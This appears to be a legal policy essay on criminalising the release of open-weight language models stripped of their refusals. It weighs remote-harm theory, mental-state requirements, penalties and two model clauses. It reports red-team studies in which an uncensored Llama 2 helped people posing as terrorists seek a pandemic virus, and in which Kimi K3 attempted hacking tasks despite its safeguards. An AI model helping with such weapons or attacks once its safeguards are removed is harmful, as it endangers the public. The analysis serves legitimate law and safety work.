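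The harm could also be extreme. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pose as terrorists seeking the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and to question two versions of Meta's Llama 2, then the largest model with public weights. The original almost always refused openly malicious requests, while a version without refusals almost always tried to help. In one to three hours, no participant got all the information they would have needed, but one came very close. The paper concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would give many people access to pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were.

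The experiment had no group that used only a search engine, so it cannot show how much the model added. Gopal and colleagues also spent about $20 training the model further on virology papers and saw no appreciable improvement. A cheap attempt at the specialised model would therefore probably have failed in 2023. Today's open models are much more capable, so either result might be different now.

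Britain has less need of a new offence because its law already makes it a crime to spread information likely to be useful to a terrorist. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of platforms that host models, argues that a language model able to rephrase the gist of a bomb-making manual would probably count as such information. If so, prosecutors could already charge people who release quite ordinary models, and Parliament might do more good by narrowing the law than by adding to it.

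### The case against

Posting a modified model causes harm only when someone else chooses to misuse it. Legal philosophers call this a remote harm. Dennis Baker's *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* discusses laws against begging, whose supporters say that beggars make a street look unpoliced and so attract criminals. Baker objects to punishing people merely for influencing what criminals choose to do. Elsewhere, Baker also treats gun possession as a remote harm, and would allow a ban only on conduct that causes harm or creates a real risk of it.

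Andreas von Hirsch treated the problem in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996) as one of fair imputation, meaning when the state may fairly hold one person responsible for another's later choice. He and Andrew Simester answered that the first person must in some way endorse or underwrite that choice. This test works well for the three releases. It covers the seller of the paid service, who coaches thieves, and the releaser of the specialised model, who asks in writing for an attack, but not the hobbyist, who asks users to obey the law.

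Andrew Cornford gives less weight to the distinction between direct and indirect wrongs. In *Indirect Crimes*, he argues that what other people might do generally has some bearing on what we ought to do, so someone who releases a model cannot ignore its likely users. But he warns that indirect offences make our freedom to do valuable things depend on other people's good behaviour. For example, a ban on models that don't refuse requests would deny them to novelists and security testers because fraudsters could misuse them.

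Duff and Marshall's *'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles* (2014) separates two reasons for creating a crime. One is that the conduct itself wrongfully causes or risks harm. The other is that punishing it would efficiently prevent harm, whether or not the conduct is harmful. Supporters of a broad offence tend to rely on the second reason. For ordinary models without refusals, the evidence on deterrence is against them, because a prosecution would remove one model out of thousands.

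The philosopher Douglas Husak argues that legislatures create too many crimes, and he returned to the subject in *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* (2022). In an earlier book he set conditions for offences that punish people for creating a risk, including that the risk must be substantial, the ban must reduce it, and the accused must bear some blame for the eventual harm. A ban on the hobbyist's model would fail the second condition, while a ban on a working weapons model might meet all three.

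Dual use is a practical problem for prosecutors. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications on the code-hosting site GitHub that run on models without safeguards. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy, but even with a large error, a prosecutor could not call many of the applications criminal from their function alone.

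Restrictions may also move activity instead of stopping it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers that nobody audits. His examples are smuggled computer chips and employees who use forbidden AI tools at work, so they are weak evidence about individual releasers. Other countries are not always more lenient. In October 2026, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

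Much of the industry opposes limits on open weights. Masnick (2026) describes an open letter defending open-weight models, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed it after their absence drew attention. The letter was about government limits on the models, not the prosecution of individuals, but a broad offence would worry the same companies and the researchers whom earlier hacking-tool laws deterred.

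The objections are strong against an offence that covers everyone who removes a model's refusals, but much weaker against one that covers only people who adapt a model for mass killing. Few lawful users would lose anything under the narrower offence, and the releaser has done more than give strangers an opportunity to cause harm.

### Which models

The simplest definition covers any model whose safeguards someone has removed. An expert can test for this in an afternoon, and releasers know whether they have done it, but it has little to do with danger. The US standards agency NIST reports that when American and British government testers gave offensive hacking tasks to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. Under this definition, anyone could repost Kimi K3 unaltered without committing the offence, while a person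 who removed the refusals from a much weaker model would be guilty.

Some regulators use the amount of computation as a threshold. Under European Commission guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes almost no computation, so it falls below the threshold.

The better definition depends on what the model can do. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) describes a draft bill by Anthropic that would let the government block a model if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Those thresholds measure harm, but a jury would need a measure of the model's abilities.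 Such measures exist for hacking. In the government tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and the best American models completed 28.5.

A fixed score would soon be out of date as ordinary models improved. The test could instead be whether the model gave substantially more help than the tools available to the public on the day of its release. Small increases from successive releases could still add up, though. For the most dangerous weapons, a legislature might prefer an absolute standard that an agency publishes and updates.

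### Which act

Modifying a model in private puts nobody at risk until a copy gets out, and researchers have to do it to study safeguards. Punishing it would require police to search people's computers for something that may never leave them. Conspiracy law already covers people who work together to build a weapons model and plan to release it, so punishing private modification may be unnecessary even in that case.

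Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so it is the obvious act to punish. The offence should be worded as "making available" a model so that it also covers paid access through a server, since customers can get the same help without holding the weights.

Advertising is easy to prove because it happens in public, and it often reveals the releaser's purpose. An offence limited to advertising would be useful against criminal forums but would miss a person who posted a weapons model without comment. Requiring a sale would have the same defect, since most hobbyists charge nothing and the releaser of the specialised model charged nothing either. Advertising and sale are more useful as evidence of intent than as elements of the crime.

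Repackagers, who make compressed copies of models, need separate consideration. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies. One took requests from the public and used a partly automated process. Models without safeguards made up only 6% of another's output. People who run such accounts may not have read a given model's description, so a fair offence would cover them only if they knew what the model was for.

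### What the releaser must have known or wanted

Strict liability is at one extreme, making the accused guilty whatever they knew. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out an argument for strict liability offences for developers whose AI agents create risks to a whole society, comparing these developers to chemical manufacturers. It also includes the counterargument that researchers are already trying to make models safe. Strict liability for individuals who release models would punish even those who weakened a model's refusals by accident.

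*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a July 2026 forum post, proposes making whoever deploys a model liable for what it does, including under criminal law. Several commenters objected. One said that an owner whose dog bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that the law should not treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim. Another asked what criminal liability would add if companies would only pay fines while individuals could go to prison.

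A comment on the same post makes the best argument against a negligence standard, which also applies to recklessness. If people can be convicted on evidence that they knew of a risk, they have a reason not to look for it. A releaser who tests a model and finds that it helps with weapons would then be in a worse legal position than one who never tests. The Model Penal Code's rule on deliberate ignorance covers a person who avoids testing because they suspect the answer, but not one who is merely incurious. A legislature could also provide that a releaser's safety tests are not by themselves evidence of recklessness if the releaser acted reasonably on the results.

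A knowledge requirement works better in a new statute than in accomplice law, because the statute can specify what the person must know. It could require that the releaser knew the model gave real help with a biological weapon, without requiring knowledge of any particular user. Requiring intent that someone carry out an attack is the safest choice under the First Amendment and the easiest to defend morally, since few would object to punishing someone who wants mass murder. But that requirement would not cover a person who knows what the model can do and publishes it because they think all knowledge should be free.

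### Whether harm must follow

If the offence required a death or a loss, it would add little to accomplice liability and would apply too late in the cases that matter most. Prosecutors would also again have to prove which model a criminal used. An offence committed as soon as the model is published avoids these problems, but it punishes a remote harm.

The middle course is to make the offence complete on publication and raise the maximum sentence if someone uses the model to kill. The releaser's punishment would then depend partly on luck, as it does for a drunk driver who happens to hit someone. The prosecutor would have to prove the link between the release and the killing only when seeking the higher sentence.

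### Defences

A research defence should let researchers share modified models with colleagues who check their results. It could cover controlled sharing, where the researcher verified the recipients' identities, had them agree not to pass the weights on, and kept a record. It would also need a matching exemption in export law, under which researchers currently face less legal risk for uploading a model publicly than for sharing it in this controlled way.

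Britain's approach to image generators, in which ministers give named testers permission, suits companies better than a student who finds something unexpected. It might still be right for models that give serious help with weapons, because few people need access to them.

Prompt withdrawal and a report to the platform, which can then look for copies, should probably reduce the sentence. A full defence would be too generous, because copies remain after the file is taken down and a releaser could wait for enough downloads before removing it. With no credit at all, a releaser who has second thoughts would have little reason to act. To cover a releaser who learns only after release that the model is dangerous, the statute would have to impose a duty to take the file down and make it an offence to ignore that duty.

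### Penalty

The maximum sentence should depend on what the person intended and what the model can do. The 20-year maximum in § 842(p) is a natural benchmark for a weapons model, and the two to five years that most British tool offences allow would suit less dangerous models. Long sentences for low-level releasers would add little deterrence if few of them expected to be caught. In practice, the maximum should exceed one year, since many extradition treaties apply only to offences that carry more than a year in prison. For a hobbyist, a platform ban or a civil order would usually do more good than prison.

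### Two model clauses

The first clause is broad and depends on recklessness.

> A person commits an offence if they make a modified model available to anyone else and are reckless about whether it will help someone commit a serious crime. A modified model is a copy of an open-weight model that someone other than its developer has changed so that it refuses fewer harmful requests or gives more help with them. It is a defence that the person took all reasonable steps to keep the model from people likely to misuse it. The maximum sentence is five years.

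The other is narrow and depends on intent.

> A person commits an offence if they make a model available to anyone else, intending that someone use it to kill or seriously injure people with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. Someone must have adapted the model to help with such a weapon, and it must give substantially more help than the tools the public could already obtain on that day. If it does not, but the person believed it did, they are guilty of an attempt. The offence does not require that anyone used the model. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

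The narrow clause has no research defence because it requires an intent to bring about an attack, which a researcher does not have. The German Federal Constitutional Court protected security testers on the same reasoning.

| Release | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist release | Uncertain, and up to the jury | Not guilty |
| Paid service | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Specialised model, with the note | Guilty if the model gives real help | Guilty, or guilty of an attempt |
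| Specialised model, no note or revealing messages | Guilty if the model gives real help | Probably not guilty |

The hobbyist assumes that a few strangers will misuse the model, so liability under the broad clause depends on whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. One jury might decide that a single model among hundreds like it added almost no risk, while another might hear from the fraudster's victim and convict. The defence of reasonable steps would not help the hobbyist, because anyone could download the file. The owners of most of the roughly 2,000 accounts in the 10a Labs survey would be in the same position, and a prosecutor could choose among them almost at will. Even if few prosecutors would use this power, it is a serious defect, because it would deter careful people from publishing but not careless ones.

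The clause is broad, but it misses some dangerous conduct. It does not cover a person who runs an unmodified model for criminals, because nobody has changed the weights. It also does not cover some builders of malicious applications. 10a Labs found that the malicious part of a hacking tool often came from instructions and software added around an existing model, not from further changes to the model. The clause's five-year maximum sentence is also too low for someone who wants a city to suffer an epidemic.

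The narrow clause does not cover the hobbyist, and it punishes the releaser of the specialised model severely if the note survives. If the training produced nothing better than the original model, the attempt provision still allows a conviction, and the prosecutor does not have to show a jury exactly what the model gets right. The clause does not cover the seller of the paid service, but this matters little because conspiracy and accomplice liability already apply to the seller, as does the Fraud Act in Britain.

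The narrow clause's main weakness is that it does not cover a releaser who leaves no evidence of intent. Suppose the same scientist trains the same model, posts it with the words "knowledge belongs to everyone", and sincerely hopes that nobody will use it. The danger is the same, but the scientist would not be liable under the narrow clause.

A legislature could close that gap by replacing the intent requirement with knowledge. The releaser would have to know that someone had adapted the model to help with such a weapon and that the model gave substantial help. The offence would still not cover the hobbyist, or a laboratory that trained a model for vaccine research, because the laboratory had a different purpose. This version would need the controlled-sharing defence, since safety researchers sometimes deliberately build weapons models to measure the danger. A maximum sentence of about ten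 years would reflect the lesser guilt of acting with knowledge rather than intent. American courts might strike this version down if they decided that weights are speech, so a cautious legislature would enact it in a separate section from the narrow clause.

### Duties on developers and platforms

Prosecuting releasers is probably not the best way to reduce the danger from most models. The original developer decides which capabilities others can later unlock. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, that would have the government or independent bodies evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is the last point at which anyone controls an open-weight model. A check then can stop a dangerous model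 from spreading, which a later prosecution cannot do. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and none of the three bills would recall models already published.

Such powers are hard to draft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports complaints from safety advocates that Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the draft. Strict criminal liability for developers would be much less targeted. Since enough further training can undo any safeguard, a developer liable for every modified copy could avoid the risk only by not publishing the model. Gomes stresses the harm this would do to countries without the hardware to train their own models.

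Developers can also leave dangerous material out of training. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it had removed data about cyberattacks from the training material while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
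| --- | --- |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts worked only partly. The released model solved about a tenth fewer tasks than it otherwise would have, but still more than twice as many as its predecessor. Good programmers can work out a lot about breaking software, and the same seems to be true of models. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It seems to have met that aim, since Constantin reports that the company itself places the released model behind the best closed models. Leaving out data might work better for biological weapons, where more of the difficulty lies in specialist knowledge. Leaving out data also makes the law easier to apply,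 because a person who wants the missing ability has to gather the data and train the model, which is much better evidence of purpose than removing refusals.

Hosting platforms have the best chance of limiting casual access. Because three accounts produce more than half of the compressed copies, a platform that applied its rules to a few accounts would reach more copies than prosecutors could by pursuing hundreds of hobbyists, and it would not have to prove anyone's guilt. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies of its models persist elsewhere. A legal duty could require platforms to remove a model that meets a published danger standard promptly after notice, search for matching copies, and preserve the uploader's records. The duty should not cover every model without refusals, for the same reasons that the criminal law should not.

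### Civil liability and insurance

Gopal and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers who publish the weights of the most advanced models, or fail to keep them secure, should pay for any foreseeable catastrophe that results, regardless of who causes it. They compared this to the liability of nuclear power plant owners, who are responsible for accidents even when they are not at fault. Developers would have to buy insurance, and more dangerous models would have higher premiums. A model that could not feasibly cause a catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. Releasing weights without insurance would carry severe criminal penalties.

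The proposal has an advantage over both model clauses because the prosecutor would need to prove only that the defendant released the model without insurance, not what the model could do or what the defendant wanted. Insurers would also have a reason to pay for good tests. But pricing cover for a pandemic that has never happened would be largely guesswork, and some insurers might refuse cover at any price, which would amount to a ban. Gopal and colleagues aimed the rule at original developers because otherwise the unknown person who modified and released the model would be liable. Extending it to modifiers would mean a hobbyist needed a certificate of no risk before posting anything.

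Europe has moved away from a special civil liability regime for AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. Gomes notes that the EU's revised product liability rules can still apply to companies that deploy modified models, but concedes that liability rules do little about non-commercial misuse. A start-up that sells a modified model has customers, assets and a reason to buy insurance, but the anonymous releaser of the specialised model would not buy it.
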